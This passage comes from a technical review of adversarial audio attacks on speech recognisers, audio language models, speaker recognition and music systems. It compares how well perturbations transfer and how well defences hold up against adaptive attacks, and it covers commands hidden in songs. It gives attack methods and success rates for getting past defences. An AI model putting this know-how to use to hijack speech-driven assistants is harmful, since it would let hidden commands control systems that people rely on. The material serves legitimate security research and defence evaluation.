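The best evidence on whether these attacks transfer between models comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 on other recognisers. On HuBERT, which has a similar design, the word error rate rose from 2% to as much as 19%. On Whisper-small, it stayed between 4.1% and 5.3%, compared with about 4% for clean speech. The result hardly changed when they computed the perturbations on HuBERT, gave the attacker the real next words, or used a universal perturbation.

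They suggest several reasons. Whisper's decoder can use context to correct a damaged word, and its encoder takes in up to 30 seconds at once, including the clean speech on both sides of the perturbation. Whisper also starts from a spectrogram, while wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn their features directly from the waveform. Whisper's training on a huge collection of transcribed speech may also have helped, but the experiment can't separate the effect of training from that of these design differences, because it didn't include a version of Whisper trained on less data.

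More importantly, the experiment only shows that Whisper resists perturbations meant for another kind of model, not that it resists an attacker who has Whisper's gradients. *Muting Whisper* and *Controlling Whisper* used those gradients to attack it, and the perturbation for Qwen2-Audio worked through the encoder of a much larger version, Whisper-large-v3. The language model in the decoder doesn't necessarily protect Whisper either. If a perturbation controls the first token, what the decoder has learned about likely sentences can help it continue the wrong output.

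The results for Seamless suggest that larger models are slightly harder to attack. At the lowest peak limit, the attack succeeded in 53% of cases on the large version and 73% on the medium one, but the gap almost disappeared when the researchers allowed a louder perturbation. In the AudioHijack tests, models of every size tested were vulnerable, but they ranged only from 2 to 9 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range to conclude much about the largest models.

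SpeechGPT was the only audio language model that resisted the attacks much better, with success rates of 15–42%. It has 7 billion parameters, like many of the others. Chen and colleagues attribute its resistance to its short list of 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in two similar models. With so few tokens, a small change to the sound will often leave the token the same, so the attacker has less control over what reaches the language model.

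Training on more varied speech might help too. The wav2vec 2.0 recogniser that Xie and colleagues attacked was trained on audiobooks. Their strongest attack raised its word error rate by 33 percentage points on audiobooks but by 183 points on Common Voice, whose speakers and recording conditions vary much more. Clip length may explain most of this gap. Common Voice clips last 5.3 seconds on average, so a three-second perturbation covers more than half of a typical clip, and a few spurious words greatly raise the error rate of a short sentence. In a related test limited to sentences of 6 to 15 words, the attack added at least 10 percentage points to the error rate in 91% of audiobook clips and 98% of Common Voice clips.

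Larger models also give attackers more abilities to exploit. *Controlling Whisper* left out the smaller versions of Whisper because they translate poorly, and an attack can't make a model do a task it isn't capable of. Similarly, a recording can't make DeepSpeech e-mail someone's calendar to a stranger, because DeepSpeech only transcribes speech.

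## Which defences hold up?

Attackers usually shrink a perturbation until it barely works, so almost any processing of the recording stops an attack that nobody designed to survive it. Lan and colleagues call resistance to such an unprepared attacker the minimum requirement for a defence. An adaptive attack is a harder test, because the attacker knows the defence and optimises through it. If g is the processing that the defender applies before the model f, and t is the target, the attacker solves

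minimise ℓ( f(g(x + δ)), t )

When g is a smooth operation such as a filter, ordinary gradient descent works. When g rounds values, as MP3 compression does, the attacker can use the straight-through estimator, which ignores g when calculating the gradient. When g is random, the attacker averages the loss over many random draws.

### Filtering and compression

The simplest defences alter the recording slightly to try to damage the perturbation more than the speech. They round the samples, add noise, smooth the waveform, remove high frequencies or compress the file. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested 22 such transformations against both unprepared and adaptive attackers. Most became ineffective once the attacker adapted.

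The results for MP3 depended on the encoder's settings. A variable bit rate keeps the output close to the original by adjusting the amount of data to what the ear can detect, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary speech by only 0.2 percentage points. But the straight-through estimator also works best when the output is close to the input. The adaptive attack reduced the defended system's accuracy by 59.8 points, with a perturbation at most 4.1 dB louder than before.

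A constant bit rate changes the recording more, which makes the estimator's gradients less useful. Attacks with a fixed cap on the perturbation did no better after adapting. An attack without a cap still succeeded, but only with a perturbation 18 dB louder, or about eight times the amplitude. Carlini and Wagner needed a similar increase to get past MP3 on DeepSpeech. This protection may not last, since Chen and colleagues expect a better approximation of the encoder to help the attacker.

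### Rebuilding the speech

A stronger transformation regenerates the sound. A neural vocoder can generate a new waveform from speech features, and a diffusion model can rebuild the sound by removing noise step by step. AudioPure, from *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023), adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to clean the recording. It processes audio before it reaches an existing system and needs no attacked recordings for training.

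The defender has to choose how much noise to add. Too little leaves the perturbation in place, while too much also masks details of the speech, which the diffusion model may then restore incorrectly. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes two ways to address this. One sets the noise level separately for each recording. The other skips the added noise and runs the denoising steps directly on the attacked recording, which gives better sound but takes longer and requires many attacked recordings for training.

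*Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) reports that a diffusion model completely stopped targeted attacks on a speech recogniser but lowered accuracy on clean speech. *TransferBreaker* reports a less favourable result for untargeted attacks on a version of Whisper-medium fine-tuned for Portuguese. The perturbations came from the public model, and the attacker did not try to get past the defence.

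| Defence | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, attacked speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| Ordinary noise remover | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion model | 29.4% | 54.4% |

The diffusion model more than doubled the errors on clean speech and still left over half the words wrong under attack. The two papers' results probably differ partly because the attacks had different goals. A defence can stop a targeted attack by making the system get one word of the target wrong, but it can also add to the errors that an untargeted attack aims to cause.

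Purification also alters voices. In *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* (2024), it reduced one attack's success rate from 99.53% to 0.39%. But with more diffusion steps, ordinary recordings quickly became less similar to the speaker's voice. The researchers therefore added a detector before the purification step so that only suspicious recordings would need to be purified.

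### Looking for contradictions

Some detectors compare several transcripts of the same recording. One design transcribes the recording whole and in segments. Ordinary speech should give the same words either way, but a perturbation optimised over the whole recording may not produce the matching part of the target transcript when the recogniser processes only a segment. Another design sends the recording to several recognisers and raises an alarm if their transcripts differ too much.

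According to *Dompteur*, comparing segments with the whole recording worked well against unprepared attackers. The inventors of this defence also tested it against adaptive attacks, but later research found those tests insufficient. An attacker who knows how the detector cuts the recording can also require each segment to produce its part of the target output.

Comparing the outputs of several recognisers only works as a defence if the perturbation doesn't transfer between them. Targeted attacks did not transfer between Abdullah and colleagues' separately trained DeepSpeech models, but a perturbation might transfer between two recognisers fine-tuned from the same public model. An attacker with access to all the recognisers can also optimise a perturbation against them together, as Sun and colleagues did with three speaker recognition models.

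A detector can also learn from examples of attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System* puts such a detector in front of its diffusion model. The detector recognised 100% of adversarial recordings, but only for the types of attack in its training data. This is little evidence of how it would perform against a new type of attack, or against one optimised to fool the detector too.

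Detectors leave the transcripts of accepted recordings unchanged, but they can reject genuine speech. Because attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can be a problem. If one recording in 100,000 is an attack, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary recordings would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every attack.

### Training on attacked recordings

Adversarial training adds attacked recordings to the training data, with their correct labels. The developer looks for parameters θ that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation within a cap ε:

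minimise over θ: E[ max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with max|δ| ≤ ε

Adversarial training is slow because it has to recompute the attacked recordings as the model changes. It usually computes them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient-sign steps and clips the perturbation back to the maximum allowed size after each one. The defence is part of the model's parameters, so an attacker with full access automatically takes it into account when optimising an attack.

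Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, compared three kinds of training on a network that identified 251 speakers. The attacks were white-box and untargeted. Some had a cap, which limited the change to each sample to 0.2% of full scale. The table gives the network's accuracy.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on one-step attacks | Training for smoothness | Training on PGD |
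|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 82% | 96% | 92% |
| One gradient step | 25% | 20% | 44% | 73% |
| Carlini-Wagner, limits the peak | 2% | 9% | 10% | 58% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Carlini-Wagner, limits the energy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

PGD training was clearly the most effective defence, and it lowered accuracy on clean speech by only two percentage points. It used 10 steps per example but also helped against longer attacks. Accuracy was about 48% after 10 attack steps, 45% after 20 and 43% after 100. Adding white noise to the training data did not help, probably because random noise rarely resembles an optimised perturbation.

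The 9% accuracy in the last row doesn't show how loud the perturbation had to be, because the attack has no fixed cap and can use a louder one if needed. Jati and colleagues suggest that accuracy was so low because the network had trained only on perturbations with a limited peak, which left it unprepared for an attack that keeps energy low instead. In a similar experiment by Chen and colleagues, an attack of this type still reduced accuracy to 0% after adversarial training, but its average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 55.9 to 37.0 dB because the training forced the attacker to use a perturbation with almost nine times the amplitude.

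In their experiment, which also had 251 speakers, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean recordings from 99.06% to 95.67% and raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 0% to 53.83%. Accuracy stayed at 0.03% under Kenansville, an attack that alters the recording through signal processing instead of optimisation.

The best combination was adversarial training plus a randomised step that groups similar frames and replaces each group's features with their average. Compared with adversarial training alone, it raised accuracy by 13.62% and made the attack take about a hundred times as much effort. The attackers had full access and averaged over the random groupings, so this is one of the better-tested defences for speaker recognition.

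### Large speech recognisers

Adversarial training is harder for a recogniser such as Whisper, which has to choose one of more than 50,000 tokens at every step of a long transcript. *TransferBreaker* takes its name from a defence that exploits what an outside attacker is likely to have, namely the public model from which the private one was fine-tuned. During fine-tuning, about half the attacked recordings come from the public model. The others use gradients from both models. The training loss is

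ℓ(f(x), y) + 4·ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + 2.5·(1/d)·‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖²

The last term penalises the private model when its internal representation h of the attacked recording differs, over d values, from the public model's representation h₀ of the clean one.

The table extends the earlier transfer test, whose result for ordinary fine-tuning is in the first row.

| Fine-tuning | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, attacked speech |
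|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| The new method | 18.9% | 27.8% |

A simpler version of the method used only perturbations from the public model for training. For Whisper-medium in Polish, it did slightly better than the full method against attacks from that model, with a word error rate of 22.4% compared with 24.2%, and it made fewer errors on clean speech. But it did worse in an adaptive test, where attackers trained their own defended copy and computed perturbations on it. The word error rate then rose to 57.6% for the simpler version and 44.1% for the full method.

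*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tests defences against a different kind of attack, which converts clean speech into WavLM features, changes them by at most 10%, and turns them back into sound with a vocoder. This attack rebuilds the whole waveform, whereas adversarial training prepares a model for small signals added to a recording. The table gives word error rates for Whisper-small on English audiobooks.

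| Attack | No defence | Low-pass filter | AudioPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.5% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| *Muting Whisper* | 99.5% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 16.3% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| PGD variant built to transfer | 78.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| Changed features | 75.4% | 68.4% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

All these attacks were computed on the undefended model, so none of the tests was adaptive. The low error rates for *Muting Whisper* therefore don't show that the defences would stop a muting sound designed to get past them. The high rates in the last row are more informative, because the defences failed even against attacks that weren't designed to get past them.

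The feature attack also seems hard to notice. Ten volunteers found no significant distortion in 92% of the altered clips when each was played without the original, and they judged the original and altered clips indistinguishable in 86% of pairs. The group was small, and every pair contained an altered clip, so there is no baseline for how often they would call two identical clips the same.

### Removing what people cannot hear

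*Dompteur*, by members of the group that attacked Kaldi with masked perturbations, accepts that attacks will sometimes succeed but tries to make them audible. Before Kaldi processes a recording, the system removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, along with everything the masking model considers inaudible. It keeps a time-frequency bin only if

S(n, k) > H(n, k) + Φ

Here S is the level of the sound in frame n at frequency k, H is the hearing threshold, and Φ is a safety margin in decibels. The researchers trained Kaldi from scratch on filtered speech so that it would not depend on the parts the filter removes. With Φ = 0, the word error rate on clean speech rose only from 5.90% to 6.10%.

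The earlier masked attack, which was made without accounting for the filter, never succeeded against this system. For the adaptive attack, the researchers passed the gradients through both filters and set no limit on the perturbation. They tried to make the system transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report", using four learning rates and keeping the quietest successful attack for each recording. The signal-to-noise ratios below are averages over 16-millisecond segments.

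| System and attack | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, unmasked attack | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | No successes |

The paper's main claim is that its system forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise, based on comparing the masked attack on Kaldi with the attack at Φ = 12 dB, where only two recordings succeeded. At Φ = 0, where the filter removes only what people supposedly cannot hear, every attack succeeded and the perturbation was only 5.4 dB louder than in the masked attack. Much of the protection therefore comes from also removing sound that people can hear. This reduces recognition accuracy more, and at Φ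 = 14 dB the word error rate on clean speech was 7.83%.

In the listening test, participants could easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from the originals and from masked attacks on ordinary Kaldi, which supports the idea behind the system. This protects people only if someone is listening. If an attacker uploads a file to an automatic service, nobody may hear the noise.

### What a defence demands of the attacker

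The best-tested defences can make attacks require more knowledge, but they don't rule them out. *TransferBreaker* measured this for its own defence on Whisper-medium, using word error rates under attack.

| What the attacker has | Polish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | 24.2% | 21.7% |
| Also the defence method, with other training data | 44.1% | 44.7% |
| Also the private training data | 48.6% | 49.1% |
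| The private model itself | 57.5% | 58.3% |

Learning the defence method helps the attacker most, raising the error rate by 20 percentage points or more, while knowing the private training data adds less than five. Developers often publish their defences, so the second row is a more realistic guide than the first. Even an attacker who has the private model causes fewer errors than an attacker with only the public model causes in an undefended version, where the error rates were 86.7% and 83.6%.

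Random processing by the defender may force an attacker who sees only scores to make more queries, because it disturbs the scores that attacks such as FAKEBOB use to estimate gradients. Chen and colleagues found that most randomised transformations still resisted such attacks when the attacker knew about the transformations. The attacker could send each recording repeatedly and average the scores, but reducing the random variation to a tenth takes a hundred times as many queries.

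Other defences force the attacker to use a louder perturbation. This is useful even when no person is listening, because a service can measure noise before it processes the speech, as Azure's verification system seems to have done with FAKEBOB's recordings. A noise check would be less useful against an attack that changes speech features, since a vocoder can produce clean-sounding speech that the recogniser still gets wrong.

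## Is a perturbation easier to hide in polyphonic music?

An attacker who hides a command in a song is still attacking a speech system, but with music as the carrier instead of speech. The masking model predicts that a dense song can hide a louder perturbation than a single voice can, and the one direct comparison supports this. But the perturbation may also have to be louder in a song, because a song contains little that resembles the target sentence. It is therefore much less certain that listeners hear less of the perturbation in a song than in speech.

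### Why a dense mix should hide more

A single tone masks only a small part of the spectrum. In Qin and colleagues' formulas, a 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz gives a masking threshold of only 9 dB at 1,400 Hz. Adding a second 60 dB tone at 1,500 Hz, a musical fifth higher, raises the threshold at 1,400 Hz to 38 dB. A band with drums, bass, guitars and a singer masks much more of the spectrum. It also keeps playing where a speaker would pause for breath, so the perturbation is less often unmasked.

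Schönherr and colleagues give another reason for choosing music or birdsong as a carrier. A spoken carrier already contains words, which the attacker has to obscure before the recogniser will return different ones. They write that this typically requires a larger perturbation, but they do not measure the difference.

A loud mix helps an attacker less than it seems to, because recognisers work with the logarithm of the energy in each band. At 1,000 Hz, the masking threshold at a tone's own frequency is about 8 dB below the tone, however loud the tone is. A perturbation at this threshold has 38% of the tone's amplitude and can raise the level there by about 3 dB or lower it by about 4 dB. A louder song can therefore hide a louder perturbation, but it also takes a louder perturbation to change the features by the same amount. The attacker gains more in bands that contain little sound themselves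 but are masked by a louder neighbouring band.

Some music may also hide a perturbation less well than speech does. Classical recordings can have long quiet passages, which expose a perturbation much as pauses in speech do. A sustained note masks the same narrow range of frequencies for seconds, but a perturbation that encodes a sentence must change several times a second, and those changes may stand out against the steady sound.

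Playback can also expose the perturbation. Converting a song to mono at a 16 kHz sampling rate, the format recognisers typically use, removes everything above 8 kHz, and a listener may notice that loss before any perturbation. An attacker can keep the full stereo file and add the same perturbation to both channels, but the perturbation then seems to come from the middle while some of the instruments masking it are at the sides. This mismatch between the ears can weaken the masking at low frequencies. Cymbal sound above 8 kHz does little to mask a perturbation below it, because masking falls off steeply towards lower frequencies.

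These drawbacks follow from how hearing works, but the experiments below did not measure how much each of them matters for a hidden command.

### The same attack on speech and music

Schönherr and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running their masked attack on Kaldi with about 70 speech clips and about 70 music clips. Each cell of the table gives the figure for 500 optimisation steps, then the figure for 1,000. As before, the word error rate is measured against the attacker's text, and the excess is the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the hearing thresholds.

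| Tolerance λ | Word error rate, speech (%) | Word error rate, music (%) | Excess, speech (dB) | Excess, music (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14 / 1.79 | 1.04 / 1.22 | 10.11 / 10.80 | 4.92 / 5.03 |
| 50 dB | 6.96 / 3.93 | 8.16 / 10.07 | 6.67 / 7.42 | 3.92 / 3.91 |
| 40 dB | 11.07 / 5.00 | 13.89 / 9.55 | 6.53 / 7.54 | 3.56 / 3.68 |
| 30 dB | 16.43 / 7.50 | 22.74 / 15.10 | 5.88 / 6.85 | 3.53 / 3.40 |
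| 20 dB | 36.43 / 22.32 | 31.77 / 31.60 | 5.49 / 6.46 | 3.39 / 3.49 |
| 10 dB | 92.69 / 76.96 | 60.07 / 56.42 | 4.70 / 5.72 | 2.98 / 3.20 |
| 0 dB | 138.21 / 128.93 | 77.08 / 77.60 | 3.05 / 3.61 | 2.02 / 2.30 |

The excess was lower in music than in speech at every setting. Even in the first row, where the optimiser did not use the thresholds, the excess in music was only half that in speech. The perturbation may have been quieter in music, or the thresholds higher, and the average excess can't distinguish between these explanations.

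The word error rates are less consistent. With tolerances of 30 dB or more, the attack worked better on speech. At 10 dB or less it worked better on music, but part of that difference arises because the original words appear as insertions when an attack on speech fails, and music has no original words. Extra steps also helped much more with speech. At a tolerance of 20 dB, doubling the number of steps cut the error rate from 36% to 22% for speech and left it at about 32% for music.

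When the excess, and so the predicted audibility, was similar, the attack mostly failed on speech and mostly succeeded on music. After 1,000 steps, speech at the strictest tolerance had an excess of 3.61 dB and a word error rate of 128.93%. Music at a tolerance of 40 dB had an excess of 3.68 dB and a word error rate of 9.55%. This is a large advantage for music, even allowing for the inserted words.

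Schönherr and colleagues allowed the attack up to 5,000 steps and required the exact target sentence. At 0 dB, the strictest tolerance, it still failed on nine of 100 music clips, the most failures in any setting. Music can therefore usually carry a chosen sentence even at this tolerance.

Their evidence from listeners is weaker. They write that listening tests confirmed that music hides perturbations more easily, but the quality ratings covered only three music clips and three speech clips, and they report no statistical comparison between music and speech. The only recording that rated well was of birds. The lower excess in music measures only what a hearing model predicts.

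### Why classical music needed a louder perturbation

*Audio Adversarial Examples* seems to show that a perturbation is harder to hide in music than in speech. When Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech with five-second clips of classical music, the perturbation averaged −20 dB relative to the carrier's peak, compared with −31 dB for speech. That 11 dB difference is about three and a half times the amplitude, though they call the perturbation slightly larger. The attack on music also ran for 20,000 optimisation steps, compared with at most 5,000 for speech. Clip length probably explains little of the gap, since Common Voice recordings also average about five seconds.

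The likely cause is that music lacks speech sounds, so the perturbation has to supply almost the whole target. Carlini and Wagner needed only a small perturbation to silence unwanted words. At least for DeepSpeech, this is evidence against Schönherr's claim that speech is the worse carrier because its words have to be obscured.

The two results are compatible because the −20 dB figure measures how far the attacker had to move the sound towards speech, while Schönherr's excess measures how much of the change exceeds what the carrier can mask.

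Suppose a perturbation in speech needs a level of 40 dB in a band where the threshold is 30 dB, so it exceeds the threshold by 10 dB. In music, the attacker might need 50 dB, but if the threshold is 45 dB, the excess is only 5 dB. According to the model, the perturbation in music is harder to hear, even though its level is higher.

This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it by measuring the required level and the threshold on the same clips. The studies also attacked different recognisers, and the excess on DeepSpeech is unknown. Their music may have differed too, because "classical music" covers both solo instruments and orchestras, and a solo instrument fills far fewer gaps than an orchestra.

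When Yakura and Sakuma played their attacks through a loudspeaker, the pop song needed less noise relative to the carrier than the Bach cello suite did for all three hidden phrases, by 2.4 to 8.1 dB for the attacks that always worked. This would fit the idea that a fuller mix makes a better carrier, but the comparison rests on two clips. If the pop clip contained singing, the difference might also be due to speech sounds that the cello lacked.

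### Speaker identification needs no words

An attack on speaker identification doesn't have to produce a sentence, so the lack of speech in music should matter less. *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition* tested such an attack on 200 pieces of Western art music, cut into 1,000 six-second segments. The attack aimed to make the x-vector network classify the music as a chosen speaker, one of ten men. The network never classified the unaltered music as the chosen speaker.

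| Carrier | Limit on peak amplitude | Masking penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Men's speech | 72.6% | 98.5% |
| Women's speech | 73.3% | 96.7% |

The table gives success rates for male targets only, because the music tests included no female targets. The first version of the attack succeeded slightly more often with music than with speech, and the second slightly less often. The network can evidently recognise a speaker even when the carrier contains no human voice.

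These results do not show whether music hid the perturbation better. Wang and colleagues do not report how loud the perturbations in music were, and their listening test used only speech.

### Songs that carry commands

In 2018, Yuan and colleagues described CommanderSong, an attack designed to hide commands in songs. Like Schönherr's attack, it uses gradients from Kaldi. According to Schönherr and colleagues, it limits the noise with methods from image research and doesn't model human hearing. They also say it worked through loudspeakers only if the attacker adjusted it to the particular loudspeaker and recording device.

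CommanderSong's average signal-to-noise ratio was 15.32 dB, so the perturbation had about 17% of the song's typical amplitude. Schönherr's attack reached 15.88 dB without hearing thresholds, a negligible difference. With a tolerance of 20 dB it reached 21.76 dB, which corresponds to about a quarter of CommanderSong's perturbation power relative to the carrier. The figures for Schönherr's attack are not broken down by speech and music, however, so the effect of the carrier can't be isolated. CommanderSong shows that commands in songs can work and, in the case of iFlytek, even transfer to a commercial service, but it provides little evidence on whether songs hide commands better than speech does.

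### Music composed for the attack

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* avoids the problem of hiding a perturbation in an existing song by generating new music that carries the attack. The researchers had noticed that translation models sometimes turn purely instrumental music into specific sentences, and they set out to control which sentence the model produces.

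They used a diffusion model that starts from random noise and turns it step by step into music, guided by a text description, chords and a beat. The optimiser kept the description fixed and adjusted the starting noise and the parts of the model that encode the chords and the beat, using gradients from the translation model. The loss measured how far the translation was from the target text and added a penalty that appears to keep the noise close to its original form.

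A translation model is unsure about music because it rarely meets any in training, and this made the optimisation unstable. The researchers therefore also rewarded a high raw score, or logit, for each correct token:

loss = cross-entropy − α · (average score of the target tokens)

Here cross-entropy is the usual training loss, and α sets the weight of the reward. The attack on Meta's Seamless Large model had ten target sentences, such as "Stop bothering me". When the researchers optimised for one output language at a time, six to ten translations per language had the intended meaning, with Italian the hardest and Mandarin the easiest. When they optimised for English, Mandarin, German and French together, nine or ten of the targets worked in each of those languages and in Italian and Spanish.

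The generated music survived MP3 compression better than perturbations added to speech did. After compression, it worked for eight of ten targets, down from nine, while the successes on speech fell from 52 to 27 of 60. However, ten targets are a small sample, and reducing the music to 8 bits per sample or resampling it to 12 kHz left only four successes.

The music also worked when played through the air in a small room, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone or phone. Between 25 and 47 of 60 trials succeeded, depending on the model, device and language. To prepare the music for this, the researchers had added other people's speech, echoes and random noise to it during optimisation.

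Twenty listeners rated the music highly, and above white noise of the same energy. The music is clearly audible, though the paper treats these ratings as evidence that it is imperceptible. The attack is meant to hide only the music's effect on the translation. A comparison with ordinary music from the same generator would have shown whether the attack made the music sound strange. The method gives an attacker more freedom because there is no original to compare the music with, so it doesn't show that a familiar song could hide the same message.

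### How people judge altered songs

Someone hearing a familiar song, unlike someone hearing a stranger's sentence, may remember the original. In *Perception-Aware Attack*, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2022) modeled how much listeners notice changes to music. They targeted YouTube's copyright detector rather than a speech system, but their listening tests are relevant to both.

The researchers altered 60 five-second clips from eight genres by adding noise or extra notes. Thirty-five students compared each altered clip with its original and rated the difference from 0 (no perceptible change) to 5 (very noisy). The researchers then stretched the timing of one clip in each pair to match the other and measured how far the two differed in pitch, rhythm, timbre and loudness. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the average rating from these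 four differences.

The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the ratings, where 1 means that both put the clips in the same order. The correlation with the ratings was 0.39 for the perturbation's energy, 0.09 for its largest sample, and 0.01 for the signal-to-noise ratio. The 0.96 probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Duan and colleagues later describe the accompanying error as a training error. On new clips, the typical error rose from about 0.4 points to 0.6 for people who had taken part before and 0.8 for new listeners. Loudness was the most useful of the four features, and leaving it out more than doubled the average squared error.

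Their attack uses this model to hide the change in a different way. Instead of noise, it adds the song's own notes, played by other instruments. If s is the song and δₖ the track of the k-th added instrument, the attacker chooses weights θₖ to

minimise D( s, s + Σₖ θₖ·δₖ )

D is the predicted rating, with lower values meaning that a change bothers people less, and the altered song has to fool the detector. In one comparison, added instruments changed the loudness more than random noise did, but their predicted rating was 2.23, against 3.86 for the noise. An addition can therefore be well above the masking threshold and still bother people less than noise, because it fits the music. A speech attack couldn't use this method unchanged, since it has to produce the features of particular words and a second guitar may not supply them.

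Denser genres don't consistently hide perturbations better. The table gives average ratings for songs altered just enough to get past YouTube's detector, first from 14 earlier participants, then 15 new ones.

| Genre and attack | Earlier participants | New participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, added instruments | 2.04 | 2.60 |
| Hip-hop, added instruments | 2.07 | 2.27 |
| Classical, added instruments | 0.71 | 1.61 |
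| Classical, masked perturbation | 2.59 | 2.56 |

Rock and hip-hop would usually offer more masking than classical music, yet people noticed the added instruments more in those genres. Those genres might have needed louder additions to fool the detector, so this doesn't refute the masking argument. As with DeepSpeech, the rating depends on both how much the attacker has to change and how well the music masks the change. The last row is a more worrying result for anyone relying on masking. Duan and colleagues adapted Qin's two-stage method to the music detector, and the result still fell in the range they describe as noticeable with slight noise.

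In another test, people heard 30-second altered clips without the originals, and those who knew a song rated the change from memory. Rock averaged 2.49 and 2.80 in the two groups, slightly worse than in the side-by-side test, while R&B averaged 0.50 and 1.43. The two tests used different clips, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Still, an attacker has little reason to assume that changes to a famous song will go unnoticed just because listeners can't play the original.

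Among people who did not know the song, 81% of one group and 70% of the other did not clearly notice anything abnormal. These figures include people who weren't sure, and there is no comparable figure for unaltered songs. For rock, listeners called the clip abnormal in at least 30% of answers.

*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* used far more data, with 200 volunteers and 18,000 pairs of ten-second clips. At least five people rated each pair. The alterations included faint noise, noise in a single critical band, changes of pitch or speed, and a smaller difference in volume between loud and quiet passages. In a second test, volunteers made 45,000 comparisons in which they heard an original and two altered versions, then chose the version closer to the original.

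The model starts from MERT, a network already trained on music, and adds a smaller network that learns to place the original and altered versions of a clip close together and other clips farther away. Its rank correlation with the volunteers' choices was 0.65 on pairs not used in training. The best existing measure reached 0.44, the signal-to-noise ratio 0.26, and three measures from speech research 0.21 to 0.27. The model's 0.65 is lower than Duan's 0.96, but its test was harder, with more varied alterations.

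Both studies suggest that signal-to-noise ratio is a poor guide to how an altered song sounds, so we can't tell from CommanderSong's ratio whether people would notice its commands. The newer model was trained on simulated alterations, some of them obvious, such as a pitch shift of up to five semitones, and not on perturbations optimised to make a recogniser detect words. Both research teams also collected their models' ratings on clips sampled at 16 kHz, which contain nothing above 8 kHz, and Duan's clips were mono. Neither model was therefore trained on people's ratings of full-bandwidth stereo recordings.

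## What changes when the target is a system that analyses music?

Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech starts from a target sentence and uses CTC loss to measure how far the recogniser is from producing it. A genre classifier doesn't output sentences, so the attack can't be used on it unchanged. But the classifier still turns a recording into scores, usually through differentiable steps, so an attacker can replace the loss and keep most of the method. Researchers have done this with classifiers, a recommender and copyright detectors.

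### What do music systems compute?

The field that builds these systems is called music information retrieval. The table lists four common types.

| System | What it computes | What an attacker may want |
|---|---|---|
| Genre or instrument classifier | A score for each label on a fixed list | A different label |
| Recommender based on sound | The distance between each pair of songs | A short distance to many songs |
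| Cover-song identification | A ranking of recordings by how likely they are to be versions of one song | A low rank for the true match |
| Fingerprinting | A set of markers that identifies one particular recording | Too few matching markers |

A classifier is most like a speaker identification system, so here too the attacker needs no alignment.

Speech recognisers are also designed for recordings in which one voice dominates. In a song, several instruments may provide evidence of the genre, often for minutes. The attacker may have to outweigh more evidence than in a short spoken sentence, but can alter the audio at any point in the song.

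The audio format matters less than it might seem. Many music systems convert songs to mono and lower the sampling rate, as speech recognisers do. Both steps are linear, so an attacker can compute gradients through them. If a system averages the two channels, a perturbation added to both arrives unchanged:

½(x_L + δ) + ½(x_R + δ) = ½(x_L + x_R) + δ

The attacker also has to keep the perturbation within the frequencies that the lower sampling rate can capture.

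### Early attacks on genre classifiers

The first attacks needed no gradients. *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* (Prinz and Flexer, 2020) describes work by Sturm, who passed songs through random filters, much like changing the settings of an equaliser. People could hear the difference but still clearly recognised the genre. The filters could drastically lower a genre classifier's accuracy, or raise it. A slight change of tempo fooled a rhythm classifier.

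Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, borrowed optimisation from image research and treated the spectrogram as a picture. Unlike the pixels of a picture, the frames of a spectrogram overlap, so each audio sample affects several of them. If the optimiser changes one frame without matching changes to its neighbours, no sound has the resulting spectrogram.

Prinz and Flexer give results from a shorter paper by the same team. The attack lowered one genre system's accuracy from 49.0% to 11.7% at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 23.0 dB. It lowered a second system's accuracy from 63.2% to 41.3% at 15.8 dB, which means the perturbation had about 16% of the music's typical amplitude. Both attacks had to make the classifier at least 90% confident in the wrong genre, which requires a louder perturbation.

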